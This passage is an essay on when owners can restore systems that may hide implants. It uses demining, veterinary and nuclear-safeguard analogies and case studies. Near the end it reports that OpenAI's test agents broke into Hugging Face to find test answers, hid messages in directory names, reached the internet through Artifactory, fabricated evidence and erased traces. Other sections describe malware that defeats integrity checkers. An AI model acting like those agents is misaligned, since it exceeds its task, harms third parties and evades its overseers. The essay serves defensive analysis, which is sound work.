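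Mine clearance has figures on the value of checking again. *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), examined countries where a second organization searches part of the land after the deminers have finished. In 2010, inspectors in five countries searched 7.1 million square meters again for $5.9 million. They found about six mines, at a cost of roughly $1 million per mine found, and often delayed the return of the land by five to ten days or more. A consultancy that GICHD hired concluded that, under the inspection standard's rules for rejecting land, the best plan was to do no sampling. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (2018) likewise found that the standard sampling plans are not always the best choice when cost is considered.

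GICHD infers from the small number of finds that the original clearance was good. That is probably largely true, but Trevelyan had noted twelve years earlier that inspectors often use the same technique as the deminers, or nearly the same, so both may miss the same mines. A low number of finds would not reveal this.

The authorities that GICHD visited wanted to keep the inspections anyway, mainly because companies competing for contracts work more carefully if they expect a check. Owners can encourage the same care in their own auditors, for example by planting test implants without telling them. The expectation of a check has no effect on an implant already in place.

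Workplace safety law often requires more caution than a plain comparison of costs would. *ALARP in the context of well integrity*, from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, cites the 1949 English judgment *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under that judgment, an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may skip a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly" meant three times, the hospital would have to carry out a third audit costing up to about 0.7 units, three times the 0.24 units it saves on average. A rule like this makes sense where the owners pay for the precaution but the risk falls on other people.

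### Harm from the outage

B includes all the harm that restoring would prevent, and that harm tends to grow as the outage continues. A hospital can book appointments on paper for a week without much trouble, but after two months it may have lost track of patients who need treatment. If the benefit of the next ten weeks of service rises from 10 units to 20, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent, and the hospital should restore after one clean audit. A level of doubt that was too high to reopen in the first week can therefore be acceptable by the ninth.

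An intruder can exploit this by making the outage as painful as possible, for instance by destroying backups, so that the owners reopen before they have finished looking. A good fallback reduces the pressure, but it can raise or lower the threshold because it lowers B and sometimes L. Suppose better paper procedures lower B, the benefit of the system, from 10 units to 6. If the main danger is that the system fails, the same procedures might also lower L, the loss, from 100 to 40, and the threshold rises to 30 percent. If the main danger is theft of patient records, L stays at 100 and the threshold falls to 12 percent. The hospital then has less reason to hurry and should wait for better evidence.

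### One implant in many systems

Suppose 100 hospitals restore the same scheduling system from the same copy, so one implant could be in all of them. If the losses simply add up, both sides of the formula are 100 times as large and the threshold remains 20 percent. But a hospital whose system fails can usually send patients to its neighbors, and it can't if their systems failed the same morning. If that raises the loss per hospital from 100 units to 300, the threshold falls to 6.7 percent.

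If each hospital decides alone, it will use the figure of 100 and restore service at 17.2 percent doubt, which is a bad decision for the group. Either someone has to decide for the whole group, or some of the hospitals should run a different system so that one implant can't stop them all.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

The formula treats restoration as a choice between now and never, but owners who stay shut can still reopen later. Waiting has value if better evidence is coming, because owners who reopen too early can't take back a stolen database or quickly replace a burned-out transformer. The hospital in the example should be willing to wait up to three weeks for the new audit method if it will be available soon. If no new evidence is coming, waiting gains nothing, because doubt about a switched-off machine doesn't fall with time.

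When the possible loss is very large, the threshold is too low for any method to reach. If an attack on the grid could cause a loss of 10 million units instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.001 percent. The owners' doubt about every assumption behind a rebuild would have to be below that, including the assumption that nobody at the chip factory tampered with the chips. Nobody can justify that much confidence, so the only sensible course is to redesign the service so that no computer in it can cause a loss that large.

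### Restoring in stages

Owners can restore a small part of a service first. If opening scheduling for one clinic has a benefit of 2 units and a possible loss of 10, the threshold for that stage is 40 percent. The hospital can open that clinic's scheduling after one clean audit, while the rest of the hospital waits for the second.

A quiet first stage is weak evidence against an implant if the intruder can wait, because attacking a single clinic gains the intruder little. The probability a that the intruder uses the implant therefore depends on how much is at stake. Suppose it is 2 percent in the first stage and 90 percent after full restoration. The threshold for full restoration is then 10 / (0.9 × 100), or 11.1 percent. The hospital's doubt of 17.2 percent is above that threshold, and the quiet weeks in the clinic barely lower it.

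An attack can also do more damage if the intruder waits. In the first month after reopening, the staff still remember how to book on paper and can switch the system off within an hour. A year later they may have thrown away the forms. If the loss from an attack has doubled by then, the threshold has fallen to 10 percent, but the hospital decided using the old figure. Since the intruder chooses when to attack, owners should calculate L for the worst moment in the period their decision covers. They can keep L down by practicing the fallback regularly.

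Restoring service in stages still limits how much the owners can lose at each step, as long as the evidence from audits and rebuilding meets each stage's own threshold.

### How other fields declare absence

People in several other fields have to announce that something harmful is absent when they can't prove it.

The international standard for mine clearance, *Land Release* (2009) from the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), requires "all reasonable effort". Deminers have met this requirement once further resources would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". They may release land where they found no mines only if their search could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of any that were there. Finding nothing is therefore not enough without a sufficient detection rate. The national authority decides how much effort is reasonable. By accepting the land, the government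 accepts the remaining risk, and a clearance organization that followed the agreed policy is in principle not liable for a missed mine.

Under the standard, fear alone also doesn't count as evidence of mines, and an authority should not list land as suspect merely because nobody can reach it. Without such a rule, deminers clear much harmless ground. GICHD (2011) cites a 2004 study of 15 programs that had physically cleared 292 square kilometers, only 2 percent of which contained mines or other explosives.

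Once an authority has released land, UNMAS expects it to watch for accidents, keep clearance teams available, and investigate any mine that turns up. The authority can also restrict how people use the land. UNMAS's advisory note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) treats a lasting ability to respond as part of the required effort, because some risk always remains. For a restored computer network, the equivalent is a team that can still investigate and shut systems down years later.

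"Reasonable" is vague, though. *Residual Risk Management* says it is unclear what counts as all reasonable effort in surveying land, although it requires a level of risk that the authorities and the people affected agree is tolerable.

Attempts to replace the word with a number have had problems. The UN once required deminers to remove 99.6 percent of mines. That leaves four mines in a field that held 1,000 and probably none in a field that held ten, so the percentage doesn't determine how dangerous the land is. *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining* argues that 99.6 percent is too low to keep mines from remaining the leading cause of death on the land, and recommends searching the same ground with several tools whose errors are independent. A later inspection standard, borrowed from factory quality control, allowed at most 35 faulty square meters in 10,000. Trevelyan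 had already objected to a similar proposed limit because he found that most Afghan minefields contained fewer mines than it allowed even before clearance. He put an acceptable level for Afghanistan at between one mine in 10,000 square meters and one in 100,000, and noted that inspectors would have to search almost the whole field to confirm it.

Veterinary authorities use probabilities more carefully. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Animal health surveillance* defines confidence as the probability that a survey would detect an infection if the population had it. This probability depends on the assumed infection rate. By the rule of three, a perfect test reaches 95 percent confidence with about 300 randomly chosen animals if 1 percent are infected, but needs about 3,000 if only 0.1 percent are. A claim of 95 percent confidence therefore means little without the assumed infection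 rate.

Like the demining standard, this measures detection, not the remaining doubt, which also depends on the prior. WOAH lets authorities combine repeated surveys, but older results should count for less, since an infection may have arrived in the meantime. An audit loses value for the same reason once the network is reconnected. Veterinarians have an advantage over auditors because a contagious disease they miss tends to spread until somebody notices it, while an implant can stay where it is.

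Nuclear inspectors face an opponent who may be hiding something on purpose, so their problem is closest to that of the owners. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear Engineering International describes how the agency matches its measurements to the size of the discrepancy it is looking for. Inspectors first look for missing items. They then weigh items or measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, to see whether part of the material is gone. To detect small, systematic shortfalls, they send samples to a laboratory that can measure with an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent.

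The IAEA words its safeguards conclusions narrowly. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors may check only specified items, and the finding quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* covers only material, facilities and other items "to which safeguards had been applied". A secret plant elsewhere in one of these countries would not contradict it. The IAEA (2022) describes a growing emphasis since 2001 on considering each state as a whole. Owners who audit only the machines they suspect can draw no conclusion about the others, and should state that limit just as explicitly.

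For computers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) to verify the integrity of backups before restoring from them, to verify the restored systems, and to use criteria to declare the recovery complete. The framework specifies results but not how to achieve them, so owners still have to choose those criteria themselves. A threshold calculated from B, a and L could be one of them.

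### One standard for everything or a decision for each function

Deminers have argued for years about whether all land should meet one standard. The inspection standard that GICHD reviewed had three levels of confidence, with the highest for land around schools, wells and houses and the lowest for little-used land. According to the standard, the lower level meant only a smaller sample, not worse clearance. GICHD replied that different checks inevitably imply that lower quality is acceptable in some places, and recommended one level for all users.

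Keeley also argues that the land deminers hand over should carry the same remaining risk, whatever method they use. He would set that risk at one in a million per year because other industries commonly tolerate that level. He applies the figure to whole countries too. By that standard, Laos, with just under 8 million people, could tolerate about eight casualties a year. It had 47 in 2023.

A fixed standard has two advantages after an intrusion. Managers who are losing money every day can't argue it down by inflating B, and it still holds if the use of the system changes. Trevelyan notes that people return quickly to cleared land, so a pasture may soon become a village. Similarly, a scheduling server may later be connected to the pharmacy, after everyone has forgotten that the hospital accepted a doubt of 17 percent for appointments only.

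But if the owners applied one in a million directly to the remaining doubt, the hospital would need six independent clean audits in a row, and with any realistic blind spot it could never reopen. Once its doubt is down to 2 percent, removing the rest is also worth only 1 unit at most. For Laos, Keeley uses one in a million as a limit on how often people come to harm, not on remaining doubt, so it corresponds more closely to q × a than to q.

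Trevelyan's view fits the formula better. The danger of a missed mine depends on how many people walk near it, so a footpath is more dangerous than a pasture with the same number of mines. GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* similarly describes clearance as a compromise between money, technical feasibility and the intended use of the land. On this view, the hospital and the grid operator are both right to use their own thresholds.

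Separate decisions make sense only if the functions really are separate, because an implant in the scheduling server threatens everything it can reach from there. If it can reach the pumps that give patients their drugs, and an attack on those would cause a loss of 5,000 units, the threshold for scheduling falls from 20 percent to 0.4 percent. The hospital can use the higher figure only if it has physically disconnected the pumps from the server or put an equally strong barrier between them. Otherwise, the whole network should meet the standard for its most dangerous function.

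The two approaches can also apply to different parts of the decision. UNMAS requires the same confidence that land is free of explosives regardless of how deminers established it, and forbids an authority to record a suspect area as clear just because few people would be affected. It does let the authority postpone work on such an area or restrict its use after release. Network owners could likewise hold every audit to one minimum standard and then decide function by function what to switch on. They would do best to agree on B, L and the resulting thresholds before any intrusion, when nobody is under pressure to restore service.

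## How defenders have decided in real incidents

In five well-documented incidents, owners had to decide what to do about a system that might still contain an implant. Their decisions ranged from destroying uninfected computers to keeping telephone networks running while intruders might still have been inside them.

### The agency that destroyed its own computers

The Economic Development Administration (EDA) is a small agency within the US Department of Commerce. On December 6, 2011, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned Commerce of a possible malware infection in its systems. Commerce traced the suspicious machines to EDA and to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

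According to FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, EDA then received a log of all 146 of its systems and mistook it for a list of compromised ones. Only two were compromised. Somebody tried to correct the mistake, but so vaguely that the people who mattered didn't notice.

Other agencies then seemed to confirm the larger figure, but they were all repeating the same error. According to Techdirt, DHS accepted the figure without checking it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote its own report expressing concern, quoting heavily from a DHS draft. Nobody caught the error for about a year, until the department's inspector general pointed it out in December 2012.

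In January 2012, EDA asked the Commerce Department to disconnect EDA's systems from the shared network. The agency lost its email and website access, and its regional offices lost access to their databases, according to the inspector general's summary, *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (Commerce Department OIG, 2013). EDA borrowed surplus laptops and an email service from the Census Bureau.

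EDA also hired a security contractor, which reported in April that it had found no "extremely persistent malware or indications of a targeted attack", according to Fox News. Fox News puts the final count of infected components at six, all easy to fix. But EDA's chief information officer wanted a guarantee that the systems were free of infection and that no malware could survive in them. According to the inspector general's full report, the outside experts couldn't give one because they would have had to prove that an infection could not exist.

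The chief information officer therefore decided to destroy all of EDA's equipment. By August 1, 2012, the agency had destroyed equipment including desktop computers, printers, televisions, cameras, mice and keyboards worth more than $170,000, according to the inspector general's list quoted in Securosis' *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak*. EDA stopped only because it had run out of money, and it planned to destroy the remaining equipment, worth over $3 million, once it had more funding. Bangor Daily News (2013) reports that Commerce officials refused EDA's request for millions of dollars to continue the destruction.

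EDA spent $4,300 on the destruction itself, $1.06 million on temporary systems, $823,000 on the contractor's investigation and $688,000 on help with planning a long-term replacement. With the lost equipment, the total comes to about $2.7 million. HuffPost's *Commerce Dept. Wasted $2.7 Million In 'Misunderstanding' Over Hacker Threat* puts that at more than half of the agency's IT budget for the year.

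The inspector general found no evidence of a widespread infection and no justification for disconnecting the systems. NOAA, which had received the same warning, removed its malware within weeks, according to CNNMoney (2013). When Commerce eventually moved EDA onto services it already ran for other agencies, it restored almost everything in just over five weeks. An EDA spokesman said the agency had acted out of an abundance of caution.

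EDA was wrong to demand a guarantee, and it also overestimated the chance of a serious implant. Drastic action might have been reasonable if 146 systems really had been infected and the NSA had independently found cause for concern. If a hidden foreign implant would have cost EDA $20 million, then spending $2.7 million to remove it was justified only if the chance of such an implant was above 13.5 percent. Nobody could have defended a figure that high by April 2012, the month before the destruction began, because investigators had found a handful of ordinary infections and no sign of anything worse.

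### Ivanti's gateways and the dormant implant

Ivanti makes gateways that employees use to connect to their organization's network from outside. In January 2024 the company disclosed two vulnerabilities that intruders, probably working for China, had been exploiting since December. An intruder who controls a gateway can copy passwords as people log in, and can then break into the network behind it.

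Owners could check a gateway with Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which compares the gateway's files with a list of approved files. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found in several investigations that the tool had missed compromises. In one, the intruder had overwritten files, changed their dates and reset part of the disk, so that the gateway looked untouched. Ivanti acknowledged that the tool shows only the gateway's current state. Even an accurate clean result could therefore mislead owners, because passwords the intruder had already copied would still work.

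At the end of January, CISA gave federal civilian agencies about two days to disconnect their gateways. An agency could reconnect one after restoring it to its factory settings, updating its software and replacing the keys and passwords it had held. CISA's staff then showed in a laboratory that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset. On February 29, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told owners to assume that a sophisticated intruder could leave an implant dormant on a reset gateway for any length of time. They urged each organization to consider this risk when deciding whether to keep using the gateways, but didn't order anyone to give them up.

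Ivanti replied that neither it nor its security partners knew of any intruder who had stayed on a gateway after the recommended updates and reset. It also argued that the laboratory technique would fail on a customer's gateway, because an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection.

Mandiant, a security company that worked with Ivanti, had reported two days earlier that one group had tried to survive resets and updates. The attempts failed because the malware did not account for a change of encryption key. Ivanti's statement was therefore consistent with the evidence, but partly because the intruders had made a programming mistake. A group with its own gateway to test on could have found and fixed the mistake.

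In January 2024, intruders used an Ivanti gateway to break into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it still warned the companies and people who might be affected that data could have been stolen.

Intruders began exploiting another vulnerability in the gateways in December 2024. This time the integrity checker detected some of the attacks. But Mandiant found malware that recalculated the checker's list of approved files so that altered files would pass, and other malware that blocked software updates while showing the administrator a fake progress bar.

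In March 2025, CISA published its analysis of an implant it had recovered from a critical infrastructure operator's gateway and named RESURGE. The implant survives restarts, interferes with the integrity checks and can alter the software that starts the gateway. In a 2026 update, CISA added that RESURGE waits for an incoming connection with a particular fingerprint and passes all others on to the real gateway. It doesn't call out to its makers, so owners who watch for suspicious outgoing traffic will see none. CISA warned that the implant might be dormant and undetected on gateways still in use.

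These findings support CISA's 2024 advice about dormancy and the integrity checker. They don't refute Ivanti's narrower claim about resets. CISA still recommended a factory reset to owners who wanted the highest confidence, using a clean image from outside the device for virtual gateways. Many separate owners paid for the precautions, so there is no single figure for the cost.

### Barracuda's replacement order

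Barracuda sells a device that filters spam and viruses out of a company's email. In May 2023 it discovered that intruders had been exploiting a vulnerability in the device since at least October 2022. It sent a patch to every device within days, and about 5 percent of those in use showed known signs of compromise.

In early June, Barracuda told customers to replace every affected device immediately, regardless of which patches it had received, and offered the new ones free of charge. Ordinarily the owners would have applied the patch, deleted the malware and kept using the device. Barracuda called the replacement a precaution. The security company Rapid7 took the advice as a sign that the malware might survive even a complete wipe.

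In August the FBI reported that the patches had been ineffective and that it considered every exploited device still at risk, even if patched. Barracuda replied that its advice had not changed. It told customers to replace any device that displayed a warning, and said it had no reason to believe that any other device was compromised. That statement depended on the company's list of warning signs being able to identify every affected device.

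Mandiant, which Barracuda had hired, reported soon afterwards that the intruders had prepared for the replacements. About a week after Barracuda's first announcement, they had begun putting a new implant, DEPTHCHARGE, on selected devices, about 2.6 percent of those compromised. They hid it in the database that holds the device's settings, so a customer who copied the settings from the old device to the new one could have copied the implant too.

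Replacing the devices was still a good decision. It removed anything hidden in the old hardware, and each customer had only one or a few small machines to exchange. Barracuda paid for the new devices, and the customers installed them. But replacement was enough only if customers also re-entered their settings from scratch or checked them.

Seven months later, in December 2023, the same group exploited a new vulnerability to put variants of its earlier malware on some of the devices. This time Barracuda repaired the compromised devices remotely and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The company may have had good technical reasons for the difference, such as catching the intruders within days instead of months. But customers had no stated standard for judging why one infection required new hardware and the other didn't.

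### Telephone networks that nobody could shut down

In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom they link to the Chinese government, had broken into large American telecommunications companies. The White House eventually counted nine victims. The intruders collected call records in bulk, intercepted some calls and messages of people in politics and government, and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

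In December 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said the government could not be certain that the companies had evicted the intruders, because it didn't yet know the full extent of the intrusion. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, doubted that any company had fully removed the intruders. Later that month, AT&T said it detected no activity by state hackers in its networks. Verizon said that it had contained the incident and that an outside security firm had confirmed this.

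An implant waiting for a signal would be consistent with both companies' statements, since it would produce no activity to detect and could be described as contained. In July 2025, Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, described the intruders as largely contained and dormant in the networks. Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for the outside assessments of their networks, and complained at a December 2025 hearing that they had not provided them. In February 2026, an FBI official still described the threat from Salt Typhoon as ongoing.

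The companies could not rebuild as Barracuda's customers had. Senator Mark Warner, who once worked in the telecommunications business, said in November 2024 that driving the intruders out would mean replacing many thousands of old routers and switches. Neuberger said that at one company the intruders had taken over a single administrator's account with access to more than 100,000 routers. If staff were 99.99 percent sure that each router was clean, and each router's condition was independent of the others, the chance that all 100,000 were clean would be about one in 22,000.

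Regulators estimated that a separate federal program to replace Chinese-made equipment in the networks of about 120 mostly small carriers would cost almost $5 billion. Replacing the largest carriers' equipment would presumably cost far more, and customers would still need to make emergency calls during the work.

The companies therefore kept the networks running while they searched, and officials tried to limit the harm a remaining intruder could do. CISA advised likely targets to use only messaging and calling apps with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the network operator and anyone hidden in its equipment from reading the contents. The encryption does not hide records of who used which network when, and the advice helps only people who follow it.

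The companies could probably have done little else in the first months. People disagree about whether they have done enough since. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but in November it withdrew the ruling in favor of voluntary commitments. Without the assessments that Cantwell requested, outsiders can't judge how likely it is that the intruders are still in the networks.

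### Hugging Face and the code that looked like a rootkit

The intruders in the Hugging Face case were OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had turned off some of the models' safeguards. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, an account of OpenAI's and METR's investigations, reports that about 700 agents took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

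noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how the intruders obtained full administrative rights over several clusters (groups of servers that staff manage together), set up copies of themselves on eleven servers and gained permission to change the company's source code. With that much control, they could have left an implant almost anywhere.

The responders then had trouble identifying what they had found. The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercises across the servers, and it closely resembled rootkits, which are implants that alter the operating system to hide themselves. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, explains in his summary for the security training organization SANS that the logs also contained the agents' monologues and partly fabricated evidence. An investigator could spend days on traces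 of an attack step that never happened.

Hugging Face rebuilt any system the team had any doubt about, rather than trying to establish whether each one was compromised, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on The Register's reporting. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a complete, working server, and replaced the passwords and access tokens that the agents had touched.

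The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery to replacing credentials on a large scale, using AI to reconstruct the timeline, and having "immutable infrastructure", in which staff replace servers instead of repairing them. A company that already works this way can rebuild a suspicious server quickly, and often for less than an analyst's time would cost. The accounts of the recovery give the share of the infrastructure that the team rebuilt, but not the cost.

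However, the team chose what to rebuild by looking for suspicious traces, so a server where the agents had left no visible trace would have stayed in use. Hugging Face was still relying on its searches for the other two thirds of its infrastructure.

### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) made two different claims in one sentence. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with the models, datasets and applications that users publish, but described the software supply chain, meaning the container images and packages that the company publishes, as "verified clean".

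The public explanation of how the company verified this is brief. According to noze's summary of the July 27 technical report, the images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes of the files). A review of the source code also found no unauthorized changes, although the agents had been able to make such changes. This is a comparison with a trusted original, which would reveal any alteration.

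It does depend on the list of expected digests. If the agents could have edited the list, or if the company computed a digest from a package built after the agents arrived, a match would show very little. The agents had administrative rights over several clusters for part of the weekend, so it matters where the company kept the list and which machine made the comparison. noze noted that no independent investigator had yet confirmed the company's findings.

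The company has no such list of expected digests for the models and datasets that users publish and constantly change, so it has to rely on its records of who changed what. "No evidence of tampering" accurately described that position on July 16.

Eleven days later the company made a stronger claim. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces passages in which it reported that, apart from five datasets connected with the test, no customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages "were affected". By July 16 Hugging Face had analyzed a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, but it was still assessing whether they had affected any customer data. The later report covers about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed partly from logs it retrieved from the outside server the agents had used as a base. Those logs are much better evidence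 than a search of its own machines. But the count covers only the actions the company was "able to recover", and its analysts could decipher most but not all of the agents' encrypted commands.

Complete logs were important because the first search missed so much. noze reports that a simple scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The analysts found the rest after working out how the agents encoded their messages, all of which had been in the logs from the beginning. The analysts also could not use their best tools, because the commercial AI models they tried first refused to examine attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they ran themselves.

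In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes such findings as bounded. For example, even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying, some data may still have left by another route. He also thinks the cautious wording of the first notice was correct given what the company knew then.

### The rebuild that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline and rebuilt it in early July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Shivam. OpenAI's agents were allowed to install software from the server, Artifactory, but they had also been using it to leave one another messages and had found a way to reach the internet through it. On July 8 the agents began hiding messages in the names of the rebuilt server's directories, and within days about 1,200 of them were using this new message board. They then exploited another unknown vulnerability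 in the same software to reach the internet again, according to OpenAI.

When OpenAI switched on the new server, which may have been clean, the agents were still running next to it and still had permission to use it. Rebuilding removes what an intruder left behind, but it can't help for long if the intruder is still there and the software has other weaknesses. Hugging Face, by contrast, cut off the agents' access and closed the routes they had used to get in.

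### How the decisions compare

| Incident | What nobody could exclude | Decision | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA, 2012 | Malware that survives any cleaning | Disconnect everything and destroy equipment until the money ran out | About $2.7 million |
| Ivanti, 2024 | A dormant implant that survives a factory reset | Disconnect and reset; each owner decides whether to continue | Spread over many owners |
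| Barracuda, 2023 | An implant that survives patching | Replace every affected device | New devices at Barracuda's expense |
| Salt Typhoon, from 2024 | Intruders still hidden in the networks | Keep operating, search, and advise encryption | No total; full replacement would probably cost billions |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Rootkits among harmless exercise code | Rebuild every doubtful system | About a third of the infrastructure rebuilt |

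The price of replacement explains most of these decisions better than how much defenders doubted the system. Officials worried more about the telephone networks than anyone did about an individual email filter, but the owners replaced the filters and kept the networks. EDA is the exception, because it chose replacement even though that was expensive and the evidence for an implant was weak.

This pattern roughly matches the threshold formula. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a strange file on one of Hugging Face's servers is a working rootkit, and that a rootkit there would do $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20,000. If rebuilding the server costs $500, the team should rebuild it without finding out what the file is, even if the chance is only 0.1 percent. The operator of a national telephone network could not rebuild it whenever there was any doubt.

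None of the public statements about these incidents specified how much doubt would lead the owners to restore or replace a system. The closest things to a standard were rules such as Hugging Face's "any doubt" and Barracuda's "any known sign of compromise". Such rules are easy to follow in an emergency, but they apply only where somebody has noticed something. EDA required certainty that its systems were clean, which no amount of evidence could have provided. The agencies that advised Ivanti's customers described the danger clearly and left the decision to each owner.

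None of these defenders faced an adversary that was clearly more capable than its auditors and also trying to stay hidden. EDA faced ordinary malware. The groups behind the Ivanti, Barracuda and telecommunications intrusions were skilled and patient, and some of their implants went unnoticed for months or longer. But human investigators eventually found and took apart much of what they left.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest to the kind of adversary that worries owners most, because they worked faster than any human team and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. They were also careless, leaving encryption keys behind, repeating steps that had already worked and filling the logs with incoherent text. In the passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company adds that a capable human attacker could have exploited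 the same weaknesses.

The agents made some attempt to hide. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence, has a section on agents trying to remove traces of their work, and noze lists cleanup and keeping access among their activities on the last day. But the agents wanted the test answers, and staying in Hugging Face's systems for months would not have helped them get those. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how a defender would fare against equally capable agents that were trying to stay.
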